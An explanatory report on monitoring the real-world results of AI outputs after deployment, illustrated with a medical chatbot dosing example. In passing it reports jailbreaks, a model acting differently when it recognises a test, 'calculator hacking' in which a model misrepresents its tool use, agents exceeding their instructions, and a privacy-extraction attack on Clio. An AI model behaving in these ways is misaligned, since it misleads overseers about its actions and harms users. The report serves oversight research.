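# Monitoring the downstream results of AI outputs as a third stage of governance

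## The three stages of governance and why risk changes after release

AI governance is the set of rules, tests, technical controls and decisions that companies and public authorities use to try to limit the harm AI systems do. Much of it focuses on the release of a new model, when the provider (the organisation that develops and supplies the model) tests it for dangerous abilities and decides whether to let people use it. Other controls act while the system is producing an answer, or after somebody has acted on the answer. Monitoring at this third stage tracks the effects of AI outputs in the world, and it matters most for risks that change after release.

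A model is a trained program, a very large set of numerical parameters that turns an input into an output. An output is the model's response to a single request, such as a paragraph, an image, computer code, or an action like sending an email. A downstream result is what happens in the world because a person or another system used or acted on that output. Users often reach a model through a deployer, an organisation that builds the model into a product with its own instructions, search tools and filters.

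Suppose a parent asks a medical chatbot how much liquid painkiller to give a feverish two-year-old. The first stage of governance, building and testing the model, took place months earlier. Testers put thousands of medical questions to the model, doctors graded the replies, engineers retrained it where it did badly, and managers approved its release. The second stage is the check on each output as the system produces it. A filter compares the dose in the draft reply with the limit for a child of that weight, and blocks the reply or adds the number of a poison centre. The third stage covers what happens afterwards, including whether the parent gives the medicine and whether the child recovers or goes to an emergency department. A hospital, poison centre or provider that can connect such events to the chatbot's answers has information that was unavailable during testing and filtering.

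Whether an output is correct does not always predict whether it leads to harm. A correct dose in milligrams can hurt a child whose parent measures it in millilitres, and a wrong dose does no harm if a pharmacist catches it. A calm, accurate reply that fever usually passes may keep a family at home with the rare child who has meningitis, and no check of the wording would flag that reply.

Published frameworks divide the life of a system differently. ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses as its template, moves from planning to identifying, analysing and evaluating risks, and then to mitigating them, with monitoring throughout. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sorts the work by whether it concerns the application context, data and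 input, the model, or task and output. According to the Knight Institute essay *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, by Mulligan, Marda and Wang, US federal agencies have to assess each use case, while the EU's AI Act assigns duties by role, some to providers of general-purpose models and others to deployers of high-risk systems. "Post-deployment monitoring", a common term for any measurement of a system in use, overlaps with the third stage but often measures only the system itself, for example by counting errors or blocked requests.

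This report uses "third stage" and "volatile risk" as working terms, since neither is established. Safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm. A volatile risk is one whose probability or severity can change quickly after a model's release, so that earlier estimates soon become invalid. Many AI risks are more stable. For example, a speech-recognition model that mishears a regional accent will keep mishearing it at about the same rate as long as the same people use it in the same way.

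### Four factors of expected harm

A simple product shows where the movement can come from:

**expected harm per day = number of uses × share of uses that yield the output in question × chance that such an output leads to harm × severity of that harm**

Suppose the chatbot answers one million medical questions a day, one answer in 10,000 names a dangerous dose, and one in 50 of those dangerous answers puts a child in hospital for an average of three days. With these invented figures, the expected harm is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.02 × 3 = 6 days in hospital for every day of operation. If use doubles and an update triples the share of dangerous answers, the expected harm rises to 36 days. Because the factors multiply, two changes that look tolerable in separate reports can together cause an unacceptable level of harm.

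The product needs a separate calculation for each kind of output, and it measures some harms poorly. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of separate chats in which ChatGPT gave harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times. Harm of this kind builds up over many chats, so dividing it among single outputs is artificial, and the unit of "use" has to be the user's whole history.

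Only some of the factors that affect risk can be observed at each stage of governance. What can be observed also depends on where the model runs. A provider can count requests on its own servers, but it cannot see how others use an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can run or alter.

| Factor | Testing before release | Checks on outputs | Monitoring of downstream results |
|---|---|---|---|
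| Number of uses | A forecast | A direct count on the provider's servers; nothing for open-weight copies | Rough figures from surveys and usage reports |
| Share of uses that yield the output | An estimate from test questions | A measurement, as far as the filter recognises the output | Only the cases that someone saves or reports |
| Chance that the output leads to harm | Small trials with people, or expert judgement | Hints in users' follow-up messages | Direct evidence, where someone can link harm to output |
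| Severity | An assumption from similar accidents | Almost nothing | Direct evidence from medical, financial or police records |

A provider with excellent tests and filters therefore still has to guess the two factors that turn an output into an injury. In the third stage, by contrast, a hospital may see the number of injured children, which is the product of all the factors, but not know which one changed.

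### What moves the factors after release

The most obvious reason risk changes after release is that more people use the system. Ten times the users means ten times the expected harm if nothing else changes, but later users usually differ from early ones. Doctors trying out a medical chatbot will spot a wrong dose that a frightened parent will miss. A provider can limit the number of users for a time by releasing in stages. The speed of growth also depends on who is adopting the tool. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), argue that products, workflows and regulation slow AI's effects on the economy, but note that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. Misuse risks can therefore grow faster than risks that arise as hospitals or banks take up a system.

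New techniques can make a model more capable without changing its parameters. The position paper *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three main sources. Inference gain comes from using more computation on each answer. With one such technique, the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Systems gain comes from tools and scaffolds, meaning software that runs a model through many steps and feeds the results back to it. Google's Big Sleep, a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Asset gain comes from data or equipment that the original testers never had, such as classified records or specialised laboratory hardware.

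Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most products built on a model do not extend its capabilities in ways that matter for safety. Those that do are cheap to build compared with training a model, and once someone works out how to build a scaffold, the method spreads freely. Tools can also raise the chance that an output leads to harm. For example, if a deployer connects the medical chatbot to a pharmacy's ordering system, the chatbot can order a wrong dose that it could previously only suggest.

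Providers change their systems too, by replacing the model or by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. A second model with fixed grading instructions labelled replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For the median kind, the rate varied more within one deployment than between one deployment and the next. For the kinds that changed most, the new model made the larger difference. The researchers warn that edits to the system prompt and other adjustments complicate the comparison. Uncertainty about the cause matters much less to the people exposed to these changes than to those trying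 to explain them, because the new rate affects them whatever caused it.

Attackers adapt as well. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to fulfill a request it should refuse. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. A jailbreak that works is easy to copy, so the share of uses that yield a dangerous output can jump soon after one person posts it and fall again when the provider blocks the prompt. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) says that companies adapt to rules in a similar way. They shift functions to another jurisdiction or pass the risk to customers downstream, and the harm reappears where fewer people are looking.

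When agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, interact with each other, they remove human judgement from the process. A clinic's agent might pass the chatbot's dose to a pharmacy's agent without anyone reading either message. Goemans and colleagues describe two further effects of wide use: monoculture, in which many organisations rely on one model and share its flaws, and cascading failure, in which one agent's error sets off others. Testing a model in isolation will not reveal either effect. Both also make the expected value a less useful guide, because failures that happen together can make one day far worse than the average.

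The factors can also fall. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) use the term "societal adaptation" for measures that reduce the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. For example, pharmacists who learn to ask people whether their information came from a chatbot lower the chance of harm without any change to the model.

### How much a clean test can rule out

Testers who find no failures have learned less than it seems, because the true failure rate could still be above zero. Suppose they put 10,000 independent questions to the model and see no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately 3/n when p is small, a result statisticians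 call the rule of three. For 10,000 questions, the upper bound is about 0.03%, or 3 dangerous answers per 10,000 questions.

No failures in 10,000 tests thus leaves an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. At 100 million uses a day, that bound allows up to 30,000 failures a day, though the true number may be zero. To lower the bound to one failure a day, testers would need 300 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of traffic. The bound also covers only outputs, so testers can't tell from it how many of the 30,000 failures would hurt anybody.

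Even this arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble real use, which they often do not. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from genuine conversations, it classified at least 98.9% of the items in every traditional test category as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT traffic. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it. To address this, the researchers take real conversations from an earlier deployment, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. The predicted rates of misbehaviour correlated strongly with the actual rates (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

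In one case, it also badly underestimated the risk. "Calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, occurred in GPT-5.4 at 35.2 per 100,000 replies, 21 times the predicted 1.7. The researchers mainly blame a mismatch between their simulation and the live system, which engineers can fix more easily than the limits of sample size. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would happen about ten times a day across 100 million daily conversations.

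Extrapolation is one way to deal with the shortage of tests. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question may get 99 refusals and then dangerous instructions on the hundredth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the fraction of dangerous replies to a question its elicitation probability. Asking a question once shows only whether the model passed or failed, whereas the elicitation probability shows how close the question came to producing a failure.

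The quantity they forecast is Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one question in n reaches. It indicates roughly how bad the worst question will be in a deployment of n questions. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each question in a small test set and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
2. Assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the three shapes that the statistics of extreme events allows. The logarithm of the share of questions above a given score then falls along a nearly straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b.
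3. Fit a and b to the ten highest scores, extend the line to the n of the full deployment, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

One can also use such forecasts to compute the chance that at least one of n questions succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). That chance can be high even when no single question is likely to succeed.

In the main experiment, the team sought instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 questions for each substance, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team went from 900 questions to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the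 scores instead of only the highest. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they reassure a provider that should worry. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the minority of bad forecasts must have been very far off.

Other limits matter for volatile risk. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword as a stand-in for useful instructions in general. The deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, whereas going from 10,000 tests to 100 million daily uses is a 10,000-fold increase, and the gap grows with each day of operation. The most important limit is that Jones and colleagues assume questions in deployment come from the same distribution as questions in the test. New tools, new users and inventive attackers all break that assumption. The method could also serve as a monitoring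 tool if run on live traffic, as the researchers suggest. The highest elicitation probability so far would then show how close a model is to a given failure.

Later work improves the estimates, but they still depend on the sample of inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that makes a copy of the model unsafe, so that harmful replies become common enough to count, and then corrects for the distortion. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep the original model and focus sampling on partial replies that seem likely to end up harmful. Both methods improve estimates of the share of uses that produce the output, but they don't estimate how likely the output is to cause harm or how severe that harm would be.

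### Is risk a property of the model?

That gap is central to a dispute about where governance should act. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) compares the search for a model that nobody can misuse to the search for a computer that nobody can use for bad purposes. The medical example supports the comparison. A table of maximum doses helps a nurse but endangers a parent who confuses two units, and nothing inside the model determines which of them will read it.

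Mulligan, Marda and Wang distinguish a hazard, the possibility of future harm, from a harm that has occurred. Even if every company reduces the hazards of its own component, the total harm may not fall, because harm arises from the way components, people and institutions interact. They give the example of Hurricane Katrina, where the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system after the levee broke, but the nearly 1,400 deaths also had to do with depleted public services and other failing infrastructure. Mulligan, Marda and Wang want regulators to start with the harm that has occurred and work back to whichever part of the system offers the best place to intervene. Paz goes further, arguing that risk assessment cannot succeed, however refined, while it treats risk as an attribute of the artefact.

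Paz's paper makes a conceptual argument without measurements, and the strong form of that argument is overstated. OpenAI's forecasts show that a provider can often predict how frequently a new model will misbehave to within a factor of a few, if usage stays similar. But no provider can determine the expected harm from the model alone, because harm depends on who asks, what they do with the answer and who is ready to catch a mistake.

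Defenders of model-level governance accept much of this. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its context, and that blanket claims for either side are unhelpful. Goemans and colleagues want to complement model-level governance, not replace it. They concede that the best-known scaffolds, including Big Sleep, ran on models at or near the frontier, so the model remains an important place to intervene. Safety engineering also offers a reason to govern the model itself. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to writing safety standards, ranks inherently safe design above protective devices, and protective devices above instructions to the user, because guards fail and people ignore warnings.

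How far that ranking applies to AI depends on whether changes to a model last. According to Ziosi and colleagues, filtering the training data may produce models that robustly lack knowledge in complex fields such as science and engineering, though it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Attackers have easily reversed attempts to remove knowledge after training. The difference is decisive for open-weight models, because a copy of the model will still lack the knowledge but won't include a filter that runs on the provider's servers.

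In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that restricting access to models relies on a single chokepoint, whereas a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can add defences at each of those steps. They acknowledge that good pre-release evaluations could give defenders more time. But they expect restriction to provide a few months at most, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about that much. The value of those months depends on how hospitals, schools and power companies use them, and they say the US government has so far done little to help these institutions prepare.

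## Where information about downstream results comes from

Information about downstream results comes mostly from records that other people made for other purposes. A provider stores chats to run its service, and a hospital notes a diagnosis to treat the patient. Records further from the model usually contain more about harm and less about the AI output behind it. The table orders the main sources by that distance and gives rough estimates of the delay.

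| Source | What goes in | What comes out | Usual delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs and classifiers | Requests, replies, tool calls | Flags and counts | Seconds to days | Events outside the chat; open-weight copies |
| Privacy-preserving summaries | A sample of conversations | Descriptions of common uses and their shares | Weeks to months | Rare uses; what users did next |
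| Deployers' records | Logs of one product or workflow | Errors in a particular task | Hours to weeks | Unapproved tools; effects on outsiders |
| User complaints | Whatever a user notices and reports | Individual cases | Minutes to months | Harm that nobody connects with AI |
| Public incident databases | News stories and submissions | Searchable case records | Days to years | Harm that never becomes public |
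| Field studies | Observations of people at work or at home | Estimates of effects | Months to years | Rare harms; newer systems |
| Hospital, police and bank records | Injuries, crimes and losses | Case files and statistics | Hours for a file, months for statistics | Whether AI played a part |

### Provider logs and automated classifiers

Providers hold the fullest record of what people asked a model and what it replied. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers screen this record in layers. Filters and fast classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless) check each exchange as it happens. Slower classifiers then re-examine the flagged exchanges, and providers periodically review the logs for failures that the fast checks missed. In the case of the feverish two-year-old, the log would contain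 the recommended dose at once. It might later contain a worried follow-up question, but it would contain nothing more if the parent went straight to hospital.

A study of Microsoft's cloud services gives some idea of how much automated monitoring misses. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of incidents between June 2020 and February 2024. An incident here is a fault in the service, such as slow responses or a failed deployment, whether or not it hurt anyone. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services.

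Some of this gap may close as the products mature, since 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. Monitor design also matters. One monitor that Chen and colleagues describe raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. An answer that gives a dangerous dose would not trigger it, because the call itself would succeed. Users often had to report faults in the content of answers. Generative AI incidents also produced more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%) and took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate, partly because reports from people often went to the wrong team first.

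The 38.3% covers only incidents that a person or a monitor caught, so monitors presumably miss a larger share of all incidents. Monitors that miss more than a third of the known incidents in a provider's own service are unlikely to do better at detecting harm outside it.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a system called Clio to find patterns in millions of chats without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a pipeline in which language models do the reading and analysts receive only descriptions of large groups:

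1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. Ordinary code computes simpler attributes, such as the number of messages.
2. Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places answers with similar meanings close together.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It assigns each one to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.
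4. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. A model reads a sample of answers from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
6. A further model checks the summaries and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.
7. Clio arranges the surviving clusters in a hierarchy, which analysts can browse as a map.

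The parent's question might end up in a cluster called "Work out doses of children's medicine". An analyst could see how large the cluster was and, by comparing samples, whether it was growing. The analyst would not learn who the parent was or whether the child recovered.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so computing costs need not prevent frequent runs. Clio also exposed misuse that looks harmless in any single conversation. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that were writing spam for search engines with the free version of Claude, and banned them.

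### What usage studies have found

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and given outside researchers access to its results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. If these figures are right, many errors will occur in consequential work, although users often have a chance to catch them.

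However, the percentages depend on Claude's own judgement of each conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if Claude is asked to find a problem in every conversation, it will always find one, however trivial. The instructions for naming clusters also favour clear descriptions of harm, so the label "uncritical sycophancy" may cover chats in which Claude merely agreed with the user. Two runs on the same data give different clusters. The published accuracy figures apply to topics, not to judgements about behaviour. Anthropic therefore advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is, and recommends fixed categories instead, including one for "nothing notable".

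The pilot was also slow. The conversations dated from April and May 2026, and Anthropic published the first results in August. A risk that doubled every month would have grown at least fourfold by then. Anthropic's own analysts avoid some of the delay, but they too refine their questions over weeks.

Studies of other services show different patterns of AI use. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions with Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, and found that productivity and learning tasks dominated. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) reports that programming accounted for 58% of the text that models processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many companies' models. Because each set of figures covers only one service's customers, neither represents AI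 use in general.

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, found a source that does not depend on company logs. Many agents connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that gives any compatible agent tools for using a service such as a calendar or a cryptocurrency wallet. Developers publish many of these servers openly, which let Stein collect 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein used automated classification to sort them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Stein also estimated use from download counts for 3,854 servers, which contain 42,498 of the tools.

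Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the sixteen months. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads, but tools for riskier tasks also grew in number. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the research, reports that the number of servers able to make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. The project was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England.

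Public repositories can give early notice of such changes. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built a calendar tool into Claude and eight months before OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT. But Stein could not observe whether agents called the tools people downloaded. One copy of a payment server might make thousands of transfers or none, and the data do not include servers that companies keep private.

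Companies publish little that would let outsiders fill these gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) scored major developers on what they disclose, using new indicators for usage data and monitoring. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The use and impact of models after deployment were among the areas where companies disclosed least, along with training data and computing power. The 2025 edition also covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the lower average does not necessarily mean that every company became more secretive.

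### Deployers' records and NIST AI 800-4

Deployers can often see more of what happens after an output than providers can. A clinic that connects a chatbot to its patient records may find out within hours that a nurse corrected a dose or that a patient returned with worse symptoms. The chatbot's provider learns this only if the clinic reports it.

Deployers don't know about all the AI tools their staff use, though. Tools used without approval are called *shadow AI*. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) evaluates a program that searches company computers for unapproved agents. The program can find an agent that isn't running by reading configuration files, but it reads only those in a user's profile and misses tools that a developer has set up inside a project folder. MCP servers on a computer run with the permissions of the user's account, so an agent's actions can look like the employee's own in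 the company's records.

In March 2026, the US standards institute NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which collects many accounts of such gaps. The report draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme.

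Five problems affected every kind of monitoring:

- Practitioners lack trusted standards and tools, and often do not know what to measure.
- Information about models and incidents does not flow well between providers, deployers and the public. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent.
- Systems change and spread faster than people can review them.
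- Competition pushes companies to move fast, and they have few incentives to report incidents.
- Monitoring requires money, computing power and experts who are hard to hire.

The evidence consists of expert opinion and published papers, so it shows which problems practitioners recognise but not how often each one occurs. Interaction between people and AI systems made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues interpret as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the topic.

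Rao and colleagues limited their scope to the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, leaving out societal indicators, economic trends and the spread of models. That scope includes the chatbot's answer but excludes most downstream results, such as the child's admission to hospital. Even the category "large-scale impacts" refers to measuring properties of the system that have wide effects. Ziosi and colleagues left monitoring out of their survey of risk management to keep its scope manageable. Participants in the NIST workshops warned of the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to find, and system logs are much easier to find than data on injuries.

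### Complaints and incident databases

Sidhu and colleagues argue that when harm is spread thinly, neither providers nor deployers may be able to detect it, so detection depends on reports from the people affected. These reports are unrepresentative. A workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that most users would ignore pop-up surveys and that only unhappy ones would answer. Other people find reporting too much trouble or do not know they can. The person harmed may also not be a user. A two-year-old, for example, has no account, and a pharmacist who receives a wrong order from an agent may not know which company's model wrote it.

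Some complaints turn into news stories, which public databases collect. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone and covers both alleged harm and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches the news automatically. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, software first identifies the companies, products and people in a sentence, and a classifier then checks whether the sentence describes an AI incident involving a given pair of them. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, so the two databases do not count the same events. Other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI.

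These databases are small compared with the scale of AI use. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) counted 109 new records in the AI Incident Database between February and April 2026, little more than one a day, and some concerned earlier events. The records also depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. A dramatic failure at a well-known company is likely to be recorded long before a slow rise in wrong doses across hundreds of clinics. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, who reviewed more than 750 records in the database, ask how incident reporting can capture harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any single case.

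Company disclosures add little to news reports. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 of 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 companies listed in the United States, then searched each company's filings with the US securities regulator for the twelve months after the incident. The filings specifically mentioned only 4 of the 307 incidents (1.3%) and included another 3 through a related legal consequence. For 278, the filings contained only general language about AI risk.

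The few disclosed cases mostly involved large financial or legal consequences, such as reported losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, the robotaxi business of General Motors. Chincholikar and Chawla detected no link between disclosure and the severity of the harm, though seven cases are too few to rule one out. They also stress that the companies may have had no duty to disclose the rest, because securities law bases disclosure on what matters to investors. The sample is skewed toward Alphabet and Meta, which account for 167 of the 307 incidents. The study still shows that an outsider who reads only company filings will learn about almost none of the incidents that have already been in the news.

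Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, propose gathering reports from every company involved in a deployment, partly because the developer of an open-weight model cannot observe its failures. They also recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier. Both measures would capture cases that newspapers never cover, but someone would still have to notice the harm and suspect that AI was involved.

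### Field studies and official records

An incident database records failures but not the far more numerous uses that went well, so it can't show how often failures occur. Researchers can measure this with a field study. For example, they could introduce a medical chatbot in some clinics but not others and compare how often children receive a wrong dose. Field studies take time. One participant in the NIST workshops said that months can pass before an organisation approves even a study that is exempt from the rules on human subjects. By then the provider may have replaced the model.

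Field studies can also miss rare harms. In the invented figures used earlier for the medical chatbot, one answer in 500,000 puts a child in hospital, so a study of 10,000 answers would probably record no such case. Studies large enough to find rare events tend to rely on logs and not to follow what happens after the AI's output. Yang and colleagues call their work on Comet a field study, but it examines who uses agents, how intensively and for what, not whether a trip that an agent booked turned out well.

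A small study can be used to check the estimates in a larger one, as METR did in its part of the Anthropic pilot. To estimate how much time coding agents save, METR had Claude judge how long each task would have taken without AI. It then compared judgements of this kind with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and the two correlated. The same approach could work for harm if researchers followed a few hundred users closely and used the results to calibrate a classifier's inferences from millions of chats.

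Hospitals, police forces and banks record harm, but their records may not show whether AI was involved. An emergency department knows within hours that a child has taken too much of a painkiller, but if its form has no question about chatbots, the record will not show whether a chatbot suggested the dose. A bank may be unable to distinguish an AI agent's payment from one the customer made. The United States has national systems for tracking aviation incidents and medical device failures, but Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported that it had no central database for AI incidents and that the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, was calling for one. Adding a question about AI to existing forms might be a cheaper first step, since hospitals and banks already investigate the injuries and losses.

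### The conflict between privacy and detail

Linking the hospital's record to the chat that preceded it would provide the best evidence about the two-year-old, but it would also reveal the family's medical history to the AI provider or their private conversations to the hospital. Clio's safeguards are designed to remove the information needed to make that link.

Discarding small clusters also removes rare events. If Clio discards clusters of fewer than 50 conversations and a certain failure occurs in one conversation out of 10,000, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 cases, too few for a cluster of their own. The cases would vanish or merge into a broader group, such as general questions about children's medicine. Anthropic also left business customers, including those who build their own products on Claude, out of the pilot, so a clinic's chatbot built on the model would not have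 appeared in the results.

Even with these losses, the protection is incomplete. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports an attack on a local copy of Clio that extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic chats it targeted, with almost no errors. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but considers such an attack on its live system impractical. It had also commissioned an audit from Imperial College London, whose researchers spent two weeks trying and failing to identify users from the pilot's results. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit left out attackers who tamper with the data, and that opening the tool to outside researchers gives more people the means and motive to attack it. The audit is reassuring about the clusters Anthropic published, but much less so about a larger programme.

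Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. That would make individuals harder to find, and rare harms too. A stricter remedy is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a published result. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data, a method M satisfies the limit when, for every set of possible results S,

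**P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)**

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about a single person. To publish a count under this rule, a provider can add random noise with a typical size of 1/ε, if each person adds at most one to the count. With ε = 0.1, the noise is around 10, which hardly matters in a cluster of 5,000 conversations but can hide a rise from 5 cases to 15. Tamkin and colleagues also found such guarantees difficult to apply to written descriptions, although Annamalai and colleagues point to a similar system, Urania, that provides them.

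Replacing names with codes keeps more detail than aggregation but protects privacy less. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the times and details of an agent's activities could be enough to identify its user, and an incident report might list both. Consent avoids some of these problems. A doctor could ask the parent whether the dose came from a chatbot and, with permission, send the conversation to the provider. This would preserve the detail that aggregation removes, but only for families whom a doctor thinks to ask and who still have the chat.

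## Which indicators to watch

Chat logs, complaints and hospital files could supply hundreds of indicators, quantities that people track because a change in them is evidence of a change in risk. A monitoring team has to choose a few, and it can arrange the candidates along the path from use to harm:

1. Exposure is who uses the system, how much and for what. For the medical chatbot, it could be the number of parents who ask about doses.
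2. Behaviour is how often the system produces the output in question, such as a dangerous dose.
3. Near misses include wrong doses that a pharmacist notices in time.
4. Harm to individuals includes the children who end up in hospital.
5. Effects on populations appear only in statistics about many people, such as a region's rate of painkiller poisoning.

Leading indicators change before harm occurs, and lagging indicators change afterwards. Exposure and behaviour usually lead, while injuries and population statistics lag. Leading indicators give earlier warning but weaker evidence. An increase in questions about children's doses may only mean that flu season has started, whereas a poisoning is clear evidence but comes too late to protect that child. How often an indicator needs to be measured depends on how quickly the harm follows. A wrong dose can injure within hours, so a weekly count of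 dangerous answers will lag behind the injuries it should predict.

The table applies the five levels to three risks.

| Level | Users in mental distress | Cyberattacks | Agents that exceed their instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Weekly users who show signs of crisis | Accounts that seek help with attacks | Agents able to pay, delete or send |
| Behaviour | Share of those users who get an unsafe reply | Harmful requests that the model fulfils | Unauthorised actions per 1,000 actions |
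| Near misses | Crises in which a friend or helpline steps in after an unsafe reply | Attacks that defenders stop before any damage | Actions that a permission check blocks |
| Harm to individuals | Self-harm; decisions the user regrets | Organisations breached; money stolen | Lost money; deleted files |
| Effects on populations | Rates of suicide and emergency visits | Total losses across an industry | Disputed payments across all banks |

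### What makes an indicator useful

A good indicator changes early, has a known denominator (the number of occasions on which the event could have happened), is hard to game and is tied to a decision. If a chatbot gives 40 dangerous answers one week and 80 the next, the rate of dangerous answers may have doubled, or it may have halved while use quadrupled. An indicator is easy to game if someone can improve the figure without reducing the harm. A provider can cut the number of complaints by hiding the complaint button, but it can't hide hospital admissions in the same way. An indicator that would not change anyone's decision, whatever its value, does not justify the expense and loss of privacy involved in collecting it.

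Few indicators pass all four tests. Hospital admissions are hard to game, but the data arrive late. The rate of dangerous answers is available early and has a denominator, but the provider usually chooses the classifier that measures it. A team therefore needs indicators from several levels so it can check them against each other.

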